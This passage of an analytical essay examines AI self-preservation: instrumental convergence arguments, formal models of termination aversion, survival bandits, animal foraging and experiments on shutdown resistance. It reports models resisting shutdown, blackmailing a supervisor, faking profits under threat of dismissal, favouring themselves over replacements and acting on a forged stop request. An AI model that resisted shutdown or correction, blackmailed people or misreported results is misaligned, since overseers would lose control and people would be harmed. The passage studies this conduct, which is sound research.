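Russell also described the argument as a small decision problem in a debate with the computer scientist Yann LeCun and others, quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell says that the best plan always includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference, and that the agent needs no survival instinct to choose this plan.

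This is correct if pressing the button has no downside. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the human will interfere. Pressing the button then raises the agent's expected reward from 0.99 to 1. But if going to the button carried a 2% chance of spilling the coffee, the agent would leave the human alone. The instrumental motive is only as strong as the chance of shutdown multiplied by the reward the agent would lose if it were shut down.

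Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extends the argument to agents whose goals nobody knows. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, but that some means, including staying in existence, are useful for a wide range of goals. Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue those means, a claim philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis.

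### Gallow's criticism and the best reply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the money. The coffee agent that leaves the button alone reasons the same way.

Gallow studies what an agent with unknown goals would pursue by imagining that its desires are drawn at random, with no possible outcome favoured over any other. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. This holds when one of the acts is staying alive, since the agent is as likely to prefer the result of its death as the result of its survival.

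The agent is more likely to stay on if survival leads to further choices. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on lets the agent choose between two others, and all three values are drawn from the same bell curve. Shutdown leads to the best outcome only a third of the time, so the agent stays on two thirds of the time. If staying on offered nine outcomes, the agent would stay on 90% of the time.

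Gallow accepts this bias towards having more choices but denies that it is a bias towards survival. He describes an agent that can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Far more of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play. The example is somewhat artificial, because the safe option leaves the agent alive with nothing more to decide, while staying alive usually brings further choices.

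*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses this fact in what is probably the best reply. A dead agent can only do nothing, but a living agent could also do nothing and, with what Tarsney calls "a modicum of idealization", get the same result. A living agent can therefore reach every outcome a dead one can, and usually others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of possibilities.

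He also proves a stronger result for agents that can adjust the probabilities of outcomes in every direction. Whatever mixture of outcomes would follow its death, such an agent could stay alive and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Unless it is indifferent between all outcomes, it will therefore almost certainly prefer to survive, and it will accept some small risk to do so.

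But doing nothing doesn't always have the same result as being off. In the shared drive example, the company shuts the old agent down and a newer system tidies the files. If the old agent stays on and does nothing, the files stay untidy. The options available if the agent survives don't include the one available through shutdown, so the proof doesn't apply. Tarsney acknowledges that real options rarely meet the conditions his results require, because most choices rule out something that the alternatives allow. His results also don't establish how much an agent would sacrifice to survive.

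*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises a related theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that each carry a reward, and shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. If we swap the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. For example, if a running agent has two states available and all three rewards are different, shutdown has the highest reward in only a third of the arrangements.

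Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where the agent spends its time on activities like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, the highest reward falls there in ten arrangements out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to leave the world and count sheep. If that were true, designers would have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. But if it is false because a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

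These criticisms weaken predictions about agents whose goals are unknown, but they don't affect Russell's example, where the goal is known and there is no coffee in Dreamland. People also don't choose real agents' goals at random, and Gallow himself says the place to object is how he assigns probabilities to desires. A more serious limit on the chess and coffee examples is that their agents care about only one thing. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent that cared about the roboticist as well as chess might similarly let him unplug it.

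### Three reasons to refuse

Rob could therefore bypass Alice for any of three reasons: it expects her to veto good bookings by mistake, it has a fixed goal that needs it to keep running, or it has termination aversion. A single refusal looks the same under all three motives, but they differ in how the amount Rob would give up to avoid shutdown changes with the situation. The table takes each motive on its own and assumes that a change in Alice's reliability doesn't change the number of vetoes.

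| Change | Expected human error | Fixed goal that needs the agent | Termination aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(a) The human becomes more reliable** | Falls, and disappears if she never errs | No change | No change |
| **(b) Another agent will finish the task equally well** | Disappears | Disappears | No change |
| **(c) Shutdown is temporary** | Falls to the cost of the delay | Falls to the cost of the delay | Falls if D depends on time spent off; otherwise no change |
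| **(d) The stakes for the world fall to zero** | Disappears | Disappears | No change |

Making the human more reliable affects the first motive differently from the other two. Suppose Rob's fixed goal is to make bookings, and it values each one at 40 whatever Alice wants. If she vetoes one booking in ten, asking her reduces the value Rob gets by an average of 4 per booking, whether or not her vetoes are right.

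The second change works only if the other agent pursues the same goal and takes over everything the first one cares about. If a replacement will finish today's bookings but nobody will make tomorrow's, Rob still has an instrumental reason to stay on. The backup cooling system in the reactor example was a partial version of this test, since it reduced but did not eliminate the damage from a shutdown.

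The answer is less clear for a temporary shutdown, because termination aversion can take different forms. If Rob gets a bonus of 1 for every step it runs, it loses 2 by being off for two steps. If it loses 10 whenever it shuts down, it loses as much from a one-second pause as from a permanent shutdown.

People may also use the pause to change the agent's goals. Gallow finds that randomly chosen desires often favour their own preservation, and he notes that an agent with such desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. To keep the test simple, experimenters should ensure that the agent expects to restart unchanged.

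Lowering the stakes makes termination aversion easier to detect. If Alice never errs, the confident Rob with a D of 10 would give up 0.5 to avoid asking her about the hotel. If every gain and loss were a tenth as large, it would give up 0.95, because her veto would prevent less harm but the penalty would be the same. If nothing were at stake and Alice still refused one time in ten, it would give up 1.

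If Rob has no termination aversion and Alice errs 2% of the time, Rob would give up 0.32 to avoid asking about the hotel, 0.032 if the stakes were a tenth as large, and nothing if they were zero. Resistance to shutdown is therefore weak evidence of termination aversion when the agent is doing an important task, but much stronger evidence when nothing depends on the agent and the agent believes this.

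### When survival looks like a fact about the world

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains self-preservation by claiming that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. If this is true of a particular agent, shutting it down makes the world worse by that agent's standards, so its survival affects the outcome.

If Rob expects its own work to be worth 40 and a replacement's to be worth 30, it will resist a handover as strongly as an agent that expects both to be worth 40 but has a D of 10. Telling Rob that another agent will finish the task doesn't help if Rob thinks the other agent will do it badly.

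Evidence about the replacement can distinguish the two cases. If the evidence shows that the replacement does work worth 38, the first Rob should resist only a fifth as much, while the second should still value its own survival at 10. This test works only if Rob judges the evidence fairly. If Rob kept finding reasons to distrust the replacement's good results, an observer could not easily tell whether it was overconfident or wanted to survive.

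The wording of a goal can cause the same confusion. An agent that wants the coffee fetched can leave the job to another robot, but one that wants to fetch the coffee itself cannot. Likewise, if Omohundro's chess player has the goal of playing well itself, rather than of someone playing well, it resists replacement even by a better player, as if it had termination aversion. But it has no reason to stay on once there are no more games to play, so to tell the two apart, a tester would need to remove the task as well as supply a replacement.

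A tester could also offer to replace the agent with an exact copy of itself. The agent would have little reason to expect the copy to do the job worse, so if it refused, it would have to care about doing the work itself or about staying on. But if it agreed, its D could still be large, because it might regard the copy as itself.

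## Does a drive to survive make an agent cautious?

Wanting to keep running can lead an agent to take risks. Suppose an operator will switch an agent off unless its score reaches 10 on its next turn. The agent can take 2 points for sure, or a gamble with a 30% chance of 5 points and a 70% chance of none. The gamble is worth only 1.5 points on average, but if the agent currently has 6 points, only the gamble gives it a chance to keep running.

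The table shows what an agent that cares only about survival does at each score. With 9 points, it takes the sure gain, which brings it to 11. With 6 points, it takes the gamble, because the sure gain would leave it at 8 and the operator would switch it off.

| Score before the turn | Chance of survival with the sure gain | Chance of survival with the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 to 4** | 0% | 0% | Indifferent |
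| **5 to 7** | 0% | 30% | Gamble |
| **8 or 9** | 100% | 30% | Sure gain |
| **10 or more** | 100% | 100% | Indifferent |

The pattern is similar if the agent also wants points. Suppose each point is worth 1 to it and shutdown carries a termination penalty of D. With 6 points, the sure gain is worth 8 − D and the gamble is worth 7.5 − 0.7D, so the agent gambles if D is more than about 1.7. With 9 points, it takes the sure gain whatever the value of D. Its utility is linear in points, so neither choice comes from outcome risk aversion. If the operator lowered the threshold to 8, the agent with 6 points would also take the sure gain.

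More time can also make the agent cautious. With two turns before the deadline, an agent with 6 points can reach 10 by taking the sure gain twice. Gambling first would give it only a 51% chance of survival.

### Agents that stop when their budget runs out

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study a more general version of this problem, called a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with random payoffs. In a survival bandit, the agent also has a budget that rises with gains and falls with losses, and it has to stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of rounds. It has no termination penalty and its utility is linear in reward, so any self-preservation is instrumental.

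The budget cannot fall below zero, so an agent with a budget of 10 counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10. The value of an action is then

(average reward, with losses capped at the budget) + (average value of later rounds, counting ruin as 0)

The first term encourages gambling, because the agent ignores any loss beyond its budget. The second encourages caution, because an agent that runs out of budget collects nothing afterwards. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the balance between the two depends on the budget and the number of rounds left:

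- With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward, because no run of losses could ruin it.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, it tends to choose the action most likely to keep it going.
- With a small budget and few rounds left, it tends to choose the action with the best possible gains and ignore how bad the losses could be.

They call the second kind of behaviour risk-averse and the third risk-seeking, while noting that the usual definitions refer to the curvature of utility.

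The agent is certain to choose the safest action for the next round if

β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max

Here β is how much that action raises the chance of surviving the round, and ε is the immediate reward the agent gives up by choosing it. This definition of ε follows the paper's proof, since the printed definition has the opposite sign. v_max and v_min are what the later rounds are worth if the agent survives with the best or worst possible budget. Suppose the later rounds are worth between 950 and 1,000 and the safe action gives up a reward of 8. The agent will certainly choose the safe action if doing so raises its chance of survival by at least 5.8 percentage points. If the later rounds were worth between 9,950 and 10,000, about 0.6 points would be enough.

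One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant whose budget is a person's satisfaction. If satisfaction falls to zero, the person ends the conversation. The table shows the assistant's options when satisfaction is at 10 and one round is left.

| Reply | Possible results | True average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask for more detail** | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| **Moderate answer** | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
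| **Very detailed answer** | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer, which could do the most damage. With many more rounds ahead, it would first ask for more detail to build up satisfaction slowly, then give the moderate answer once satisfaction was high enough. In the paper's calculations, it stops choosing the risky answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A randomly generated problem with ten actions and rewards from −20 to 20 showed a similar shift from gambling to caution as the number of rounds grew.

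### A small test on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on a simple gambling problem. The player starts with $1 and chooses a coin each round. A silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game stops if the player runs out of money. The gold coin pays $0 on average, so an agent with no budget limit would never choose it. But if the player can't lose more than it has, starting with gold is better in a three-round game, with an average final budget of $6.88 against $6.50 for starting with silver. In a ten-round game, always choosing silver leaves the player with $11, while starting with gold leaves it with about $10 on average.

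In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver. All five chose silver in the ten-round game.

The paper does not claim that these results are statistically significant. The ten-round answers are also weak evidence, because an agent comparing the coins' averages would choose silver too. Gemini 2.5 Pro left the cap on losses in the final round out of its calculation for that game and still reached the right answer.

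The three-round answers depend partly on how the models interpreted the question. The prompt required a losing player to pay $10 but did not specify what happens to the $9 that a player with $1 cannot pay. o3 assumed that the player ended up with nothing, whereas GPT-4o described a balance of −$9. If the player still owes the money, starting with silver is better, with an average of $4 rather than $2, so GPT-4o's caution may have been correct under its reading of the rules.

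### Who pays the rest of the loss?

The same question puts the assistant in conflict with the person it works for, whom economists call the principal. The assistant treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 10 because the conversation is over, but the person may bear the whole loss. She would prefer the moderate answer, which averages 7 for her, to the very detailed one, which averages 4.5.

In the earlier model of termination aversion, the "off" curve had the same shape as the "on" curve, so an agent with a D of zero would still care about the full loss of 100 after being switched off. In the survival bandit, the "off" curve is flat because nothing that happens after the agent stops affects its utility.

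Raising the penalty for the worst result doesn't help, because the assistant would also count a loss of 1,000 as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend making a safe alternative more attractive. For instance, if the reward for a neutral result rose from 1 to more than 9, the assistant would ask for more detail. They prove that designers can always find a suitable reward if the safe action and the harmful one share no possible results.

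The paper claims that if the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, no change to the rewards could rule out the very detailed answer. This is too strong when there is one round left. The designers could rule that answer out by rewarding the −20 result, which only the moderate answer can produce, but this would reward the assistant for annoying people.

The paper also considers making the agent plan further ahead. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the remaining rounds divided by the safer action's advantage in survival. A longer horizon makes the assistant more careful with its budget, but also gives it a much stronger instrumental reason to resist shutdown. An assistant shut down with one round left loses about 7 in expected reward, while one shut down with 200 rounds left and high satisfaction loses about 1,400.

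These results come from a simple model with one resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent. Real agents may not know how close they are to running out of budget, or may misjudge what happens when they do.

### Hungry animals

In 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues studied a similar choice in seven yellow-eyed juncos, which are small songbirds. The birds chose between a feeder that always gave the same number of seeds and one that gave a varying number with the same average. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* reports that the birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it.

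The biologist David Stephens formalised this pattern as the energy-budget rule. An animal should avoid variable food sources if it expects to get enough food, and choose them if it expects to starve. Suppose a bird can make one more visit before dark, either to a feeder that gives 2 seeds or to one that is equally likely to give 0 or 4. If the bird needs 2 seeds to survive the night, the steady feeder guarantees survival. If it needs 4, only the variable feeder gives it a chance.

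Lim and colleagues later pointed out that this preference should disappear when an animal's reserves are very low or very high. The agent in the score example is also indifferent when it has 4 points or fewer, or 10 or more.

The evidence for the rule is mixed. Many researchers have tested it, and *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* describes the overall support as weak. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice chose between two levers that delivered the same average amount of sugar, one steadily and the other unpredictably. Mice that were neither hungry nor thirsty used both levers equally, while mice deprived of food or water preferred the steady lever. The rule predicts the opposite if hunger means expecting to starve. But a hungry laboratory mouse may not be in danger of starving, so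 the result doesn't necessarily refute the rule's logic.

In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food when the next patch was close and were indifferent when it was far away. The rule predicts a shift in this direction, but the rats did not start to prefer the variable food.

People came closer to the prediction in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, which used a foraging game. Players based their choices on the probability of starving, which they had to estimate from their reserves, the available food and the number of steps left. This probability explained their choices better than standard economic models did. It affected them less when the experimenters presented it as the chance of winning nothing in a casino.

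Animals may also appear cautious because of how they remember amounts. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) describes a theory by Juan Reboreda and Alex Kacelnik in which memories of larger amounts are less precise. Suppose an animal remembers a reward of 2 as anything from 1 to 3, a reward of 4 as anything from 2 to 6, and a reward of 0 exactly. If it compares one memory of each option, without taking survival into account, it will choose a sure 2 over an even chance of 0 or 4 about 53% of the time.

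Predators give animals another reason for caution. An animal with large reserves, or with young to raise, has more to lose by dying, so it should take fewer risks to find food. Biologists call this asset protection. Hunger can weaken this caution. *The ecology of human fear* reports that hungry spiders ate as much under the threat of predation as without it. More cautious animals do not always live longer. *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees* found no link between how quickly birds resumed feeding after signs of a predator and whether they survived the year.

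Many animals also avoid unfamiliar food. A wild rat may eat only a little of a new food at first, which limits the damage if it is poisonous. This resembles uncertainty aversion, but it protects the rat's own body. An office agent with the same habit might avoid a new deletion tool because unfamiliar tools had led to its shutdown before. It would have no similar reason to avoid a familiar tool that destroyed other people's files.

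### The case for survival as a source of caution

Karni and Schmeidler (1986), in *Self-preservation as a foundation of rational behavior under risk*, use survival to explain why people would follow expected utility theory. As Robson describes their model, a person chooses a gamble in each period, dies if their wealth falls to zero or below, and tries to maximise their chance of surviving to the end. The value of each level of wealth is therefore the chance of surviving from there, and the best gamble has the highest average value. This is the rule of expected utility theory, with the chance of survival as the utility.

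Suppose the agent in the score example has two turns left. After the first turn, its chance of survival will be 0 if it has 4 points or fewer, 30% with 5 to 7, and 100% with 8 or more. With 6 points now, the sure gain gives it a 100% chance of survival and the gamble gives it 51%, so it takes the sure gain. With 5 points, the sure gain gives it 30% and the gamble still gives it 51%, so it gambles. The agent follows expected utility theory in both cases but is cautious only in the first. The theory requires its choices to be consistent with each other but allows any attitude to risk.

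Some evolutionary models derive caution from selection for survival. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, argues that natural selection favours survival over any amount of growth. A population with a 1% chance of extinction in each generation has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 generations, however fast it grows. A slower-growing population that never risks extinction will outlast it. Levy, in *Evolution of Risk Aversion*, similarly finds that maximising the chance of having descendants forever leads to risk aversion.

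Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, argue that the degree of caution should depend on how much is at stake. In their model, an individual's fitness, meaning its number of offspring, is

(1 − w) + w × reward

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how important the choice is. Over many generations, selection favours the option with the highest geometric mean of fitness. For two equally likely results, this is the square root of their product. Suppose the options are a sure reward of 1.1 and an even chance of 0.5 or 2, which averages 1.25. When w is close to 1, the geometric means are about 1.1 and 1, so selection favours the sure reward. When w is 0.1, they are 1.010 and 1.022, so it favours the gamble.

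A very bad result lowers the geometric mean sharply, and a single zero makes it zero. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* makes a related point about survival. The chances of surviving successive periods multiply, so if the chance in any one period is zero, the overall chance is zero. Animals that maximise fitness should therefore give extra weight to the worst outcomes, much as the cautious agents in Buchak's theory do.

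These arguments work best when the safe option guarantees survival. Sinn's cautious population can avoid extinction entirely, but the agent with 6 points and one turn left has no option that guarantees survival. If survival counts as 1 and shutdown as 0, the geometric mean is zero for both options, so it gives no reason to prefer the sure gain. The arguments also concern the survival of a line of descent, and an individual can sometimes help its line survive by dying. For example, a honeybee that stings an intruder usually dies but may help save its colony.

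A more practical argument for a survival motive is that operators can deter an agent that has something to lose. Suppose an agent with a D of 10 can take a forbidden shortcut worth 5, which it keeps even if caught. If the operators catch and shut down more than half of the agents that take the shortcut, the agent has no reason to take it. An agent with a D of zero and no later work to lose would still take it.

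But this threat has no effect on an agent that expects to be switched off soon anyway, such as one with 4 points and one turn left. It also gives other agents a reason to hide what they do, since the penalty applies only if the operators find out. Payments could give an agent something to lose without making it value its own operation.

### Harm to others and correction by people

A survival motive gives an agent no reason to avoid harm that doesn't threaten it. Suppose the AI assistant with satisfaction at 10 can no longer ask for more detail. The moderate answer has a 10% chance of ending the conversation and the very detailed answer has a 5% chance, so an assistant with a survival motive chooses the very detailed one. But the expected harm to the person is 2 from the moderate answer (a 10% chance of losing 20) and 5 from the very detailed one (a 5% chance of losing 100). Adding a termination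 penalty would strengthen the assistant's preference for the more harmful answer. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 that counted the whole loss and had no termination penalty would instead give the moderate answer.

A survival motive also makes human correction a danger to the agent. Suppose an agent has 11 points at the deadline and the operator wants to check its score. There is a 20% chance that the operator will find 2 points the agent didn't earn, lower its score to 9 and switch it off. For an agent that cares only about survival, the check is as bad as any other event with a 20% chance of destroying it, so the agent has a reason to block it.

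If the agent had 9 points and there was a 20% chance that the operator would find 2 missing points, it would welcome the check. In each case, it judges the check by how it might affect its survival, even if the operator's corrections are always right. An agent that was cautious about outcomes but had no termination aversion would care whether a wrong score could lead to harm, such as the operator trusting it with files it was likely to damage. It could have a reason to ask for the check even with 11 points.

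## What do shutdown experiments show about an agent's motive?

In the examples so far, we knew each agent's termination penalty, D, because we chose it. Nobody has written down a utility function for a language model such as GPT-5 or Claude, so researchers have to infer its motives from what it does. A model might avoid shutdown because it thinks the order is a mistake, because it wants to finish its task, or because it has termination aversion. Models have avoided shutdown in several experiments, but few of those experiments can distinguish between these motives.

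### The unfinished maths problems

The best-known experiment is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

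Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered resistance to 2%. *Existential Indifference* (2026), which studies how models write about their own ending, reports resistance as high as 97% despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

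In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind looked for the cause in a similar environment. They ran 1,000 trials of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro under each set of conditions and counted how often it went straight on to the next problem and so accepted the shutdown.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| **No instruction about shutdown** | 7% |
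| **Told to allow shutdown** | 84% |
| **Told that shutdown comes first, and how to comply** | 100% |
| **Also told that it will be wiped and replaced** | 100% |
| **Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task** | 100% |

Any action other than complying counted as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Under the last three conditions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs.

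Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it often misread the situation. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply under the original instructions, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It failed less often after being told to allow shutdown, but it wondered this in 89% of the remaining failures. This is closest to the first motive, because Gemini doubted that the user really wanted it to stop. The unfinished task also mattered, since Gemini wrote in these remaining failures that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress.

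The last condition in the table is the most informative about termination aversion. Once the task is finished, a model that wants only to finish it has no reason to stay on, but one that dislikes being off has the same reason as before. All three models accepted the shutdown. This does not show that D is zero, because a model that values obeying the user at 10 will accept shutdown whenever D is below 10.

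The results of threatening to wipe and replace the model are weaker evidence. Thorstad treats the threat as another change that eliminated resistance, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda added it to instructions under which models had already stopped resisting. Testing whether permanent shutdown makes models resist more would have required adding the threat to the original, ambiguous instructions.

Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a general survival drive. The title of their published paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also gives incomplete tasks as the cause. They added that some of the models they tested still resisted when told to put shutdown first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own environment and found them less effective than their own instructions.

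The two groups therefore largely agree about the motive, but people disagree about how worrying it is. In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one commenter argues that a model will find reasons to avoid shutdown whatever goal it has in a given session, so it needs no lasting desire to survive. One of the investigators answers that if people can set the goal for each session, they can also set a rule that shutdown takes priority. This is a good answer for goals that come from a prompt, but such a rule might not override a goal acquired in training as easily.

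### A replacement with the same goals

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested sixteen models in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In one version, the researchers gave the model no particular goal and said that its replacement had the same goals. This should remove the instrumental motive to avoid shutdown, but most models still blackmailed the supervisor. Some wrote that they could not verify the claim about the replacement, and others reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of an inherent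 desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

The version with a matching replacement therefore rules out the instrumental motive only for models that believed the description. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* adds that in these scenarios the model could preserve its goal only through a harmful act. A model might have treated the scenario as a problem to solve.

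### A treasure behind poison

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for resources. The agents move around a grid, use up energy and die if they run out. The researchers did not instruct them to survive.

In one experiment, agents were instructed to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models always followed the instruction. In another version, they had to cross a poison zone, and the prompt included a warning that an agent that stepped on it would "die soon". GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the instruction only 33% of the time in this version, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still followed it every time.

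The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per condition. If so, a fall from 100% to 33% means two agents went for the treasure instead of six. For a single model, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The overall result is more convincing because, across all eight models, the number of runs in which the agent went for the treasure fell from 45 out of 48 to 31.

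But the drop does not show termination aversion. On the safe route, agents usually advanced 14 steps. On the poisoned route, even the models that always followed the instruction advanced only about 6.7 steps on average, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would have had no reason to walk into the poison. The experiment would be better evidence about D if the agent could deliver the treasure first and die afterwards.

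Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned self-preservation from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive. This is plausible, but it could mean that the models learned to value their own operation, or that they act like someone afraid of dying only when a story gives them that part. Also, when a character dies in this experiment, it is removed from the grid, but the model that controls it isn't shut down.

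In a second experiment, two agents start next to each other with little energy and no food, and each can kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of runs, but in only 17% when the researchers added a sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 50% to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its attacks reflected a real survival instinct, because they became rarer when death was only part of a game. But a model following a familiar story could also attack less, since a cooperative game calls for a different story from a fight for survival.

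### Threats of dismissal

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the job of preparing a company's annual reports and told them they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. All four reported the results correctly in the two profitable years. In the last of the three loss-making years, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 each reported a false profit in four of five runs, and Qwen3-235B did so in two of five.

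The comparison is between profitable and loss-making years, so it does not isolate the effect of the threat of dismissal. A model might also hide a loss to please the board. To measure the threat's effect, researchers would need to compare loss-making years with and without it.

Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 1,000 cases and tested 20 models on it. In one case, an AI system that allocates medical resources faces a more efficient competitor and can secretly alter the competitor's test results. The safe choice may lead to the system's shutdown, while the risky one preserves the system by harming others. Because the risky option always combines survival with harm, a model might choose it because it dislikes shutdown, or because it cares little about the harm and wants to keep doing its job.

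Each model had to give an answer for users to see and another expressing its hidden thoughts. GPT-5-Chat chose the risky option in 0.9% of its visible answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%, and it refused to answer in about a third of the cases. These gaps are hard to interpret because asking for hidden thoughts may prompt a model to make them differ from its visible answer.

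### Swapping the model's role

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating aversion to being shut down. In each scenario, a company is deciding whether to replace its AI system with one that scores slightly better on standard tests. The same model advises the company twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. Its self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

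Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. The rate was 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models often justified keeping the current system by citing the cost of switching, but dismissed the same cost when they played the newcomer.

The design removes two of the three motives. No human gives an order that the model might think mistaken, and a model that wants the work done well can leave it to the better system, provided it believes the test scores. Termination aversion remains a possible explanation, but a simpler one is that the model may argue for whichever side it has been assigned.

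Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the same systems as outsiders. A model playing the newcomer generally gave the same advice it gave as an outsider, but some models with high rates often disagreed with their own outside judgement when they played the current system. This does not rule out the lawyer explanation, because the newcomer always has the better average score, so a lawyer for the newcomer and a fair judge would often give the same advice.

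The rate also changed with how the model's role was framed. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the current one lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% for Qwen3-30B, and from 33.2% to 16.7% for its version that reasons before answering. This fits the idea that an agent might regard a close copy as itself. Telling the models to accept replacement lowered the rates further, to 32.1% and 3.2%.

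A low rate of refusing replacement may not reflect good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse results.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve other models. An agent's own D cannot directly explain this behavior, because the agent's operation is not at stake. If models protect others as readily as themselves, they may be following a general idea that shutting down AI systems is bad.

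### Stop requests during coding work

The newest figures come from *ShutdownMod*, in which Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models. They inserted a stop request at different points in recordings of coding tasks and noted how the model responded. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check the request's digital signature. Continuing to work also counted as non-compliance.

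Most models nearly always stopped. Non-compliance averaged 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, two standard sets of coding tasks, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the models could not check signatures. In another 32 tests per model, they hid a forged stop request in a file or database result that the model read while working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

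| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
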